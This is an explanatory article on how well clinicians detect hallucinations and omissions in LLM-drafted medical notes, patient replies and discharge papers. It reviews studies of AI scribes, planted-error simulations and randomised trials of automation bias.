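# Can clinicians reliably spot errors in medical text written by AI?

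## How AI-written medical text is checked, and what a check can miss

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that writes and interprets text. Hospitals and clinics use LLMs to draft medical documents that clinicians used to write themselves, but clinicians remain responsible for the result. Two checks are meant to catch errors before they affect a patient. Before an organisation adopts a system, experts read and score a sample of its output. Once the system is in use, the clinician reads each draft and approves or corrects it. Both checks depend on the reader noticing when well-written medical text is wrong or incomplete.

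### The texts and their errors

The most familiar product is the AI scribe, which drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) describes three stages: speech recognition turns the sound into words, a further step identifies who spoke them, and an LLM condenses the transcript into a note. Each stage can add errors, such as a misheard drug name, a husband's symptom attributed to his wife, or a detail that the LLM drops or makes up. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England had found scribes making mistakes in both drug names and diagnoses.

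An invented example illustrates the errors. A 62-year-old woman sees her doctor about a painful knee. She mentions that she stopped taking apixaban, a blood thinner, a week ago because of bruising, and that her sister has diabetes. The doctor tells her to avoid ibuprofen.

| Error | In the consultation | In the draft note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | Nobody mentions chest pain | "Denies chest pain" |
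| Altered statement | The doctor advises against ibuprofen | "Ibuprofen as needed" |
| Misattribution | The patient's sister has diabetes | "History of diabetes" |
| Omission | The patient stopped apixaban a week ago | Nothing about apixaban |

The recording is the source here, meaning the record, transcript or report from which the LLM makes its text and against which a reader can check it. A hallucination is a statement that the source does not support. An omission is information in the source that matters and that the draft leaves out. Commission error is the wider term for any wrong, added or altered statement, so it covers the top three rows of the table. (Strictly speaking, the source does not support the altered and misattributed statements either, and studies draw the line around "hallucination" in different places.)

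Other drafts start from written material. An LLM can summarise years of records for a doctor about to meet the patient, and a summary of this woman's chart might list apixaban as a current drug because it missed the latest entry. LLMs also draft discharge papers, which explain the hospital stay and the next steps to the patient and the family doctor. If she goes into hospital after a fall and a scan shows a small lung nodule, the draft might describe the fall correctly but leave out the repeat scan for the nodule. LLMs draft replies to patients' messages too. Suppose she is back on apixaban and writes that her stools have turned black. A draft might correctly explain that iron tablets can cause this, but black stools in someone on a blood thinner can also mean internal bleeding, so the reply should tell her to seek care at once.

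Reviewers have to check diagnostic advice against the facts of the case and medical knowledge, because no transcript can settle whether the advice is right. For example, a clinician might describe a hot, swollen knee, and the LLM might suggest gout without mentioning that the joint could be infected. This counts as an omission if a competent doctor would have thought of infection.

### Rating a sample and approving each draft

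In a pilot at the University of California, Davis in July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, so that the health system could judge the tool before deploying it widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes the short questionnaire they filled in. It asked whether the draft wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit, left out anything the physician would have written, contained anything made up, or showed a bias that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients. The physicians scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk if nobody corrected it). Recording an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram scored 2, falsely stating that the patient had diabetes scored 4, and omitting a CT scan that the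 clinician had discussed scored 5.

The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, they found an error that they scored 4 or 5. These figures count only the errors that the physicians noticed. Each physician judged notes of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, without comparing them with a transcript. Taylor and colleagues list such a comparison as a possible improvement. A physician who had forgotten that the patient mentioned losing weight would not have noticed if the draft left it out. The physicians did have an advantage over outside experts, because they had been in the room.

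The same physicians also had to correct and approve their drafts. According to the vendor's figures for 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. Physicians gave full marks to 68% of the drafts they scored, so many drafts may have needed no change, and the ratings don't support treating unchanged notes as unread. Editing figures can't show whether a physician approved a note unchanged because it was good or because they read it carelessly and missed its errors.

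Official guidance relies on clinicians both to check each output and to help measure a product's accuracy. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* instructs health organisations to "ensure users review and approve any product outputs" before anyone acts on them. It also advises them to ask suppliers for evidence of accuracy, including rates of errors and omissions validated by prospective users such as clinicians. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the individual user accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record and requires them to check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful.

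Ease of checking also affects regulation. According to NHS England guidance, a product that only produces transcripts, which a qualified user can easily verify, is probably not a medical device, but one that summarises with generative AI probably is. The same guidance lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, among the risks that organisations must reduce. Organisations must also audit their documentation and review incident reports rather than rely only on the clinician's signature.

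### How common expert rating is

Reviews of the research broadly agree on who does the judging, although no single percentage covers the whole field. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, analysed 71 studies, most of them about answers to medical questions or advice to patients. They included only studies with human raters, so their review cannot show how often researchers do without them. In 56 of the 71 studies the raters were all clinicians, and 40 of those panels had five members or fewer (20 had only one or two). Raters most often scored the text on a five-point scale, and only 12 studies asked them about the potential for harm. The limitation that the studies reported most often was that the ratings were subjective, so another panel might have scored the same text differently.

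*Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a 2026 review, covers 19 studies of systems that combine speech recognition with an LLM. Fourteen of the studies used human evaluators for the LLM's output. Eight had clinicians or other domain experts assess the system, and six used satisfaction questionnaires.

Evaluations of AI scribes rely more on satisfaction once the scribes are used in working clinics. *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies, ten of which compared automatic summaries with ones that clinicians had written. But of the four studies that tested a scribe in live consultations, two used surveys and two relied mainly on interviews. None of the 16 used an established validation framework. Ekstrom looked at six published evaluations of scribes in real use and found that five systematically measured both time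 savings and clinicians' satisfaction or burnout. None reported a structured comparison of AI-written notes with human-written ones. The sample was small, and one person chose it to illustrate a pattern. A larger review in *The Lancet Digital Health* covered 52 studies and, according to *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026), similarly found that satisfaction was consistently high and formal audits of accuracy were rare.

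*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the simulated studies, panels of clinicians mostly scored qualities such as accuracy, completeness and empathy. In studies of live use, researchers often counted how many drafts clinicians used and asked whether they would recommend the tool. At one health system, staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts. Such low use suggests that clinicians reject many drafts, which counts in favour of their review, but it does not show whether the drafts they accepted were correct.

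*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, a rating framework published in 2025, reasonably argues for expert review on the grounds that clinicians can spot subtle errors and dangerous advice that laypeople or automated systems may miss. It cites a test in which medical experts answered 82.3% of questions correctly, against 64.3% for Claude 3 and 55.8% for GPT-4. Those models are several generations old, so the margin is a poor guide to current systems. A larger problem is that answering questions correctly is a different task from finding mistakes in someone else's text. Clinical knowledge is surely necessary for much of that second task, but it may not be enough, either for experts or for the LLM judges (language models instructed to assess text) that some evaluators now use instead.

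Sometimes the clinicians who check AI-written notes also assess whether the AI scribe is safe. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 study of one medical group, clinicians considered the scribe safe provided that someone reviewed each note before submission. The evidence on safety came from clinicians who audited random notes of their own, so they could easily miss an omission that they had already missed when approving the note.

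### Why an omission is hard to see, and why fluency is no help

A reader who sees a commission error, such as "ibuprofen as needed", can doubt it and look it up. An omission leaves no text to question, so the reader can notice it only by comparing the note with the source or with what they expect the note to contain.

Readers can notice that a standard item is missing because they expect to see it. A doctor reading a note about chest pain will probably notice if it doesn't mention breathlessness, because such notes normally do. Expectation doesn't help with facts specific to the patient. If a patient with knee pain takes apixaban and the note omits this, the note still looks complete, because nothing else in it would lead a reader to expect the drug.

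Reviewers rely heavily on the source to check a text, and how much of it they have depends on the document. The doctor who held the consultation remembers it for at least a few hours. An expert who rates the note for a study has only what the researchers supply. Fully checking a summary of a long record means reading the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. NHS England suggests that buyers ask suppliers whether the user can review the transcript and how long the system keeps the audio. Without a transcript or a recording, nobody can establish later what a note left out.

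Fluent wording also hides errors. People who write in a hurry often leave signs, such as a gap, a question mark or an unfinished sentence, and old dictation software produced obvious nonsense when it misrecognized speech. An LLM produces likely sequences of words, and its false sentences have the same grammar and clinical tone as its true ones. It can also turn a garbled passage in the transcript, which would have alerted a human reader, into fluent text. Two of the errors that Taylor and colleagues list would look ordinary in a medical note. One was an instruction to have blood drawn in one week, when the doctor had meant one week before the follow-up appointment. In the other, a draft listed an anxiety drug as the patient's when the patient's spouse was taking it.

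Ekstrom points out that automation bias is well documented for software that recommends decisions, but that its strength is still unknown when the software writes the account of the visit. The worry is plausible, though. A warning symptom missing from the history can affect the diagnosis, the orders and the next clinician's reading, and by then the AI-written note may be the only account anyone consults.

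### Measuring a reviewer

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer finds errors. The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct texts or statements that the reviewer flags as wrong. Both are needed because a reviewer could catch every error by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 notes contain a serious error, and a reviewer flags 7 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 sound notes. The catch rate is 35% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The reviewer has flagged 56 notes in total, or 5.6%, nearly three times the true error rate of 2%. An administrator who saw only that total might conclude that the review was strict, or even too strict, although it missed 13 of the 20 serious errors.

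Measuring either rate requires knowing which notes contain errors. Researchers can plant errors or compare each text closely with its source before the reviewer sees it. The Davis pilot did neither, so it provides a count of perceived errors but no catch rate.

When nobody knows the truth, researchers often fall back on inter-rater agreement, which is how far independent raters give the same text the same verdict. For scores on a scale they may report a correlation. For yes-or-no verdicts a common measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

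kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two doctors each flag 10 of 100 notes but have only 4 flagged notes in common, they agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, or 88% of the notes. Two raters who each flagged a random tenth of the notes would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Low agreement is a bad sign because contradictory verdicts cannot both be right. But even high agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, since two doctors who read a note without its source can both miss the apixaban error.

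### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether an AI scribe is safe enough to adopt. Its reviewers check 100 of the scribe's notes and find no serious errors. How reassuring is that?

Let p be the share of notes with a serious error, s the catch rate and n the number of notes. For any one note, the chance that it contains a serious error and that the reviewer catches it is p × s. The chance that the note produces no finding is then 1 − ps, and the chance that all n notes produce none is

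(1 − ps)^n

If an AI scribe puts a serious error in 2% of its notes (p = 0.02), perfect reviewers (s = 1) would find nothing in 100 notes with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the reviewers catch only one serious error in three (s = 1/3), that probability rises to (1 − 0.02/3)^100, or about 51%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, perfect reviewers would need to check 149 notes and the weaker reviewers 448.

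The one-in-three figure is an illustrative assumption, and measured catch rates vary with the task. The formula also assumes that the notes are a random sample of those the scribe will go on to write, and that each has the same independent chance of error. Real errors may well cluster. Ekstrom notes that accuracy falls as cases become more complex, so a pilot in which volunteers try the scribe on simple visits would have a lower p than the hospital will face later. The formula also ignores false alarms and treats every serious error as equally likely to be found.

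That last assumption matters most if the hospital is considering a second reviewer. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching any given error, independently of the other. Together they catch five in nine errors, and the probability of a clean sample falls from 51% to about 33%. But suppose instead that a third of the errors are obvious to everyone and the rest are omissions that nobody can see without the transcript. One reviewer still catches a third of the errors, and the probability of a clean sample is still 51%. Adding reviewers would not change either figure, but giving them the transcript might.

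A low catch rate also causes harm once the AI is in use, if the same clinicians approve its drafts and catch errors at the same rate. If 2% of 10,000 notes have a serious error, clinicians who catch one in three would correct about 67 of the 200 and sign the other 133 into the record.

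## Doctors editing AI drafts: a simulation with patient messages and a trial with discharge papers

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how often physicians catch errors by planting some in AI-drafted replies to messages sent through a patient portal, the website or app patients use to write to their clinic. Their study, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, appeared in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 messages from invented patients, along with AI-drafted replies, which they edited and "sent". Four of the drafts each contained a serious planted error, and the researchers checked whether those errors remained in each physician's final replies.

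### Four flawed replies

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medication. Many such typos are harmless, but some can point a patient to the wrong medicine. For example, hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, is only a few letters different from hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety. Another draft gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, which a physician can notice only by knowing the current guidance.

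In the other two errors, the draft failed to recognise an emergency. One patient's message described urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the draft did not respond to them. A clot in a leg vein can break loose and block an artery in the lungs, so a patient with such signs needs care at once. In the other case, a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. It can be fatal without hospital treatment. It also causes vomiting and stomach pain, and the draft offered generic advice about stomach viruses.

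Most physicians let each error through. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with any given one. The ketoacidosis draft was at the bad end of that range, since only five physicians flagged the problem. On average a physician missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, which gives a catch rate of about one in three. Only one physician fixed all four. (The counts and the average don't quite match. If 15 physicians missed one error and at least 13 missed each of the others, they missed at least 54 of 80 opportunities, or 67.5%. The gap is too small to matter.)

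For each flawed draft, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent it unchanged. The other 11 to 13 edited it, but only five to seven fixed the error. So at least four physicians, and perhaps as many as eight, edited the draft but left the error in.

The physicians still liked the drafts. In a survey after the task, 95% agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Since 15 of the 20 physicians considered the drafts safe and 19 had sent at least one error, at least 14 did both. Their opinion had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of these errors. But physicians who overlook an error have no reason to rate the tool lower for it, so poor checking can raise a tool's ratings.

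### Omissions and factual errors

epocrates describes the errors as either objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. The drug name and the vaccination advice are inaccuracies, and the clot and ketoacidosis drafts are omissions. If omissions are harder to spot, physicians should have missed the two emergencies more often.

The evidence for that is weak here. Fifteen physicians missed the ketoacidosis, and the reported average implies about 13 misses on each of the other three errors, including the clot. A difference of two physicians in 20 could easily be chance. Physicians also often missed the inaccuracies. Roughly two-thirds of them sent the message with the misspelled drug name, even though that error was visible in the text.

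These omissions were also easier to check than a fact missing from a visit note that has no transcript, because the physicians had the patient's message, which contained the warning signs. That was enough to reject the stomach-virus reply, but the draft also gave them an explanation that fitted some of the symptoms.

Medical Economics lists several possible reasons for the misses. Physicians may rely too much on the tool (automation bias) or assume its answer agrees with their own. A plausible answer may stop them from considering another diagnosis. Tired, overloaded physicians may also read less carefully. The simulation can't separate these explanations, because all 20 physicians worked from drafts. Without a comparison group that wrote replies from scratch, nobody can say how many of the 15 would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. Randomised trials that give physicians wrong chatbot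 advice are a more direct test of automation bias.

### How far the simulation applies to a real inbox

A sample of 20 physicians is too small to estimate precisely how often physicians miss such errors, but it is enough to rule out that they nearly always catch them. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 43% to 82%, and for 15 of 20 it runs from about 53% to 89%. The small number of errors is a bigger problem, because recruiting more physicians would not fix it.

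Four drafts can't represent the range of mistakes an LLM makes, and a different typo or a more obvious emergency might have given a very different figure.

Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were flawed, which is probably a higher rate than physicians would see in practice. In the Davis pilot, physicians found a serious error in 5.3% of draft notes, although notes are a different kind of text and that figure covers only the errors they noticed. Biro and colleagues suggest that even in their simulation, seeing mostly good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If they are right, physicians would catch a smaller share of errors in a real inbox, where flawed drafts are probably rarer.

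It also matters whether the physicians knew that some drafts contained errors, because a warning would presumably make them read more suspiciously. Medical Economics describes their task as reviewing and editing the drafts, which is closer to answering routine messages than to searching for mistakes. If they weren't warned, the miss rate of two-thirds is closer to what happens in ordinary use, but if they were, physicians probably miss even more errors in practice.

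Using invented patients, by contrast, would tend to lower the catch rate. A family doctor often knows the patient, can check the chart or phone them, and knows that a mistake could hurt someone, none of which applied here. But doctors answering real messages also face interruptions and a full clinic, which make errors easier to miss. It is hard to say which of these effects is largest, so one in three is best read as the catch rate for this task, and there is no obvious way to convert it into a rate for clinics.

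### Discharge papers in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026, reports a trial with real patients rather than invented ones. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. In one group, staff assembled the discharge papers from standard templates. In the other, an LLM wrote a draft and clinicians edited it before signing. The model was open-weight (released by its developer for others to run) and ran on the hospital's premises. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional papers and 58 with LLM-assisted ones.

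The trial's main question was whether families understood the discharge information in a way that matched the record. At follow-up the difference between the groups was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10, so the LLM made no detectable difference to families. The results on editing are more useful here:

| What the researchers counted | Total | Edited or corrected | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
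| LLM drafts | 58 | 48 | 83% |
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 27% |

An unsupported addition is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, whereas a wrong expansion starts from an abbreviation that is in the record. Doctors' abbreviations can be ambiguous. "OM", for example, can mean otitis media (an ear infection) or osteomyelitis (a bone infection), and an LLM that writes the term out in full may write the wrong one.

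The gap between 82% for the additions and 27% for the abbreviations is large even for such small samples. The 95% confidence intervals, about 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%, don't overlap. But they treat each error as independent. If the model expanded one common abbreviation wrongly in many drafts, or if a few clinicians did most of the editing, the 22 cases contain less information than they seem to.

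Overall, the clinicians corrected 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%. This combined figure has little value because it depends on how many errors of each type the drafts contained. At the same correction rate for each type, clinicians would correct about 77% of the errors if there were 40 unsupported additions and four wrong expansions, but about 32% if there were four unsupported additions and 40 wrong expansions. A hospital that switched to a model that made fewer unsupported additions but just as many mistakes with shorthand could therefore see its overall catch rate fall even if its clinicians read just as carefully.

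Twenty errors of these two kinds remained in the final papers, 16 of them wrong expansions. But the trial's assessors rated no discrepancy in either group's final records for physicians as seriously consequential. This is evidence for the workflow and should be weighed against Yesil's description of a safety net with holes. Many of the remaining errors may have been trivial. Clinicians may even have noticed some of them and decided they weren't worth fixing. Comparing the texts can't rule this out, because it shows only what clinicians corrected.

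Still, 58 LLM-assisted records are too few to rule out rare harm. If 5% of such records had a serious discrepancy, a sample of 58 would contain none about one time in 20. It is also unclear whether clinicians removed dangerous errors from the drafts or the drafts never contained any. Rating the seriousness of errors in the unedited drafts would help to settle this. The trial took place at a single centre and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

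### Why the number of edits doesn't show how many errors remain

Clinicians can edit most drafts and still miss most of the errors. They edited 48 of the 58 discharge drafts, but the papers went out with 16 of the 22 wrong expansions still in place.

An edit count includes the errors that clinicians corrected, mixed in with changes of tone or detail, but not the errors they missed. Suppose that clinicians at each of two hospitals edit 80 of 100 drafts and correct 15 errors. If the first hospital's drafts contained 20 errors and the second's contained 60, five errors remain at the first and 45 at the second, even though the editing figures are the same.

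The size of clinicians' edits doesn't tell us much about whether they caught errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, and notes that researchers commonly used message length and edit distance, which is the number of changes, such as inserted, deleted or replaced characters, that turn one text into another. Correcting "hydralazine" to "hydroxyzine" replaces only three letters but could prevent a serious mistake, while rewriting a friendly opening might take 80 characters without correcting any error.

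Many edits have little to do with clinical safety. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of the changes that physicians made to AI-drafted messages. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling were so frequent that they created the largest total burden. Correcting a wrong appointment time is worthwhile, but it is little evidence that the same physician would notice a missed clot.

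Very large datasets have the same limitation if researchers look only at changes. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses 146,681 exchanges at Stanford Health Care, each with the patient's message, the LLM's draft and the clinician's final reply. Comparing the draft with the final reply shows what the clinician changed, but it can't distinguish a false sentence the clinician left in from a true one. A person or another system has to judge the unchanged text separately.

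### What editing costs

Careful editing takes time, which drafting tools are supposed to save. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing burden at Dartmouth by comparing LLM drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. They used a language model to check each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Content missing from the draft counts as an expected addition, and draft content with no match in the reply counts as an expected deletion. The two are combined into a score that estimates how much editing the draft would save, assuming that adding and deleting take equal effort.

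The best commercial model the researchers tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer a current model. It scored 0.26, which corresponds to a 26% reduction in edits. About a fifth of what it wrote matched the clinician's reply, and its drafts covered 43% of what the clinician had wanted to say. A small model the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.25. These scores come from 100 partly synthetic messages.

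The researchers also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician to edit. The score was 0.24, which means a colleague's reply would save about as much editing as the best LLM's. Heavy editing is therefore weak evidence that a draft is bad, because clinicians differ a lot in what they choose to tell a patient. For instance, some thought that advice on what to do if symptoms change places too much of a burden on patients.

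The score also assumes that clinicians would edit until the text matched what they would have written themselves. The physicians in Biro's simulation evidently didn't, since seven to nine of the 20 sent each flawed draft unedited. Accepting wording other than one's own is sensible and saves time, but the physician may also accept a different line of thought. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The LLM's reply suggested that the medication might require some change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

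Dartmouth's article warns that editing may take physicians longer than writing, but the researchers haven't yet measured editing time. Their health system did not allow them to use the models on live messages. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks having to edit 75% of a draft may cancel the benefit, and guesses that physicians would need to edit less than 30% for the benefit to be substantial.

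*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital that measured time. Seventeen physicians prepared discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Eight edited LLM drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Editing a summary took about 59 seconds less than writing one, while editing a referral took about 53 seconds more, but either difference could be due to chance. Writing a referral from scratch took only about three minutes, so there was little time to save.

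The Kyoto trial also provides some of the better evidence that editing is worth the effort. Ophthalmologists who did not know how each document was written rated the unedited LLM drafts lowest overall. They rated the edited drafts above documents physicians wrote alone in most areas of quality, including hallucinations and possible harm. However, only one specialist rated each case, and the department had helped develop the LLM tool. The ratings also can't show how many errors remained after editing, but they suggest that clinicians improve drafts even if they miss some errors.

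Evidence from speech recognition, an older technology, is similar. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed the notes it produced. Those errors were probably easier to spot, since misheard words tend to stand out more than an LLM's fluent mistakes. The review also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which is a long time in a busy clinic.

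### Which errors the doctors caught

In the two main studies, clinicians often missed wrong statements as well as omissions. They corrected 27% of wrong abbreviation expansions, and physicians corrected the ketoacidosis reply, an omission, 25% of the time. Correction rates were only slightly higher for the typo and the outdated vaccine advice, at about a third. The exception was the unsupported additions in the discharge papers, where the rate was 82%.

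A better guess is that clinicians catch text that clashes with something they already have in mind. A doctor who has just treated a child knows what happened, so an invented finding or instruction stands out. A wrong expansion of an abbreviation is less jarring because it appears where the doctor expects a medical term and has the same initials as the right one. To catch it, the doctor has to read the phrase word by word or go back to the shorthand. The physicians in the simulation had never met their patients, so they had no memory of the case to compare with the draft. They had to work out from the message that the child might have ketoacidosis, and the draft had already suggested something else.

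This explanation fits the figures, but neither study tested it. The studies differed in the clinicians, the documents, the stakes and how errors got into the text. The additions may also have been longer than the expansions, and so easier to see. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving the same flawed drafts to clinicians who had treated the patient and to clinicians who hadn't.

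If the explanation is right, telling clinicians to read more carefully is a poor remedy for the errors they miss most. Showing the original shorthand beside each expanded abbreviation might work better, as might having software flag doubtful passages. For patient messages, a physician could decide how urgent the problem is before opening the draft. Yesil recommends that hospitals audit by comparing unedited drafts with final records. This would show that "osteomyelitis" stayed in the final record, but an auditor would still need the doctor's original note to know that the child had an ear infection.

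## Physicians given wrong advice by a chatbot: two randomised trials

Biro's simulation couldn't show whether the AI drafts caused the missed errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested causation more directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, using diagnostic advice instead of draft messages. They randomly assigned physicians to receive either sound or partly wrong advice on the same cases. The study came out as a preprint in August 2025 and later in the journal NEJM AI.

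### Six cases with optional advice

The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. A computer assigned 22 to each of two groups. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, advice from GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. One group could read the model's advice unaltered. For the other, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The trial's registry record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

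An earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earned one point. The findings, the final choice and the next steps earned one point if partly right and two if fully right. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

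| Outcome | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

(The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't equal the simple gaps between the averages.)

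Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The harm therefore occurred even though physicians could ignore the advice altogether, which is harder to do with a draft they have to sign.

The averages cover all six cases, but both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points, twice the overall gap. Scores also varied more in the group given planted errors (standard deviation 30.5 points, compared with 19.7 in the other group), which is consistent with some answers going badly wrong while others were unaffected. But physicians who noticed an error might also have stopped trusting the sound advice, in which case part of the gap would come from the other three cases.

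### What a lower score means

Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias. They randomised the physicians, so the wrong advice almost certainly lowered the scores. It is less certain that the scores fell because physicians failed to notice the errors, since the scores don't measure what they noticed.

A physician could spot an error, reject the advice and still score lower than the other group, which had the benefit of good advice. That benefit may be large. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians used either conventional resources alone or an LLM as well. They scored 42.6% without the LLM and 71.4% with it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points, which is almost exactly the 28-point gap estimated above. If good advice helped as much in the later trial, physicians who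 caught every planted error and fell back on their own reasoning would have scored about as badly as the physicians given wrong advice actually did.

The physicians probably did not catch every error, and other evidence suggests that good advice adds much less than the gap between the two groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. If sound advice adds only two points, nearly all of the gap must come from errors that misled physicians. A third group with no AI advice would have helped to settle this.

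Physicians can also miss an error and lose few points, for example if the error affects only one of the proposed next steps. The 14-point difference therefore can't be converted into a catch rate, and it doesn't mean that physicians missed 14% of the errors. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, because that would require counting how often physicians rejected sound advice.

Recording each physician's answer before and after the advice comes closer to measuring whether physicians spot errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an LLM's answer with the passages it cited, and could change their own. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong, and in 17 of those (35%) the physician gave up the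 right answer. Average accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of that gain may have come from thinking about the question again.

Dermatologists in a 2025 experiment, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, were more resistant to AI advice. They kept their correct answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%), but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their answer only 10% of the time. Ignoring nearly all advice protects doctors from wrong advice, but it also makes the tool close to useless.

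### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers described automation bias in aviation long before LLMs existed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 account, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes it to limited attention. People who already have a machine's answer can save effort by not working out their own, and they are more likely to skip that work when busy. AHRQ, the US healthcare quality research agency, calls the loss of vigilance that Biro and colleagues suspected in their simulation "automation complacency", and notes that it is worst with highly reliable systems. Clinicians might therefore read an AI scribe's notes less carefully if its rate of serious errors fell from one in 20 notes to one in 200.

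The evidence on time pressure is more mixed than this account suggests. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and did so about as often with time pressure as without it. However, time pressure seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger.

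Simpler medical software has misled doctors too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

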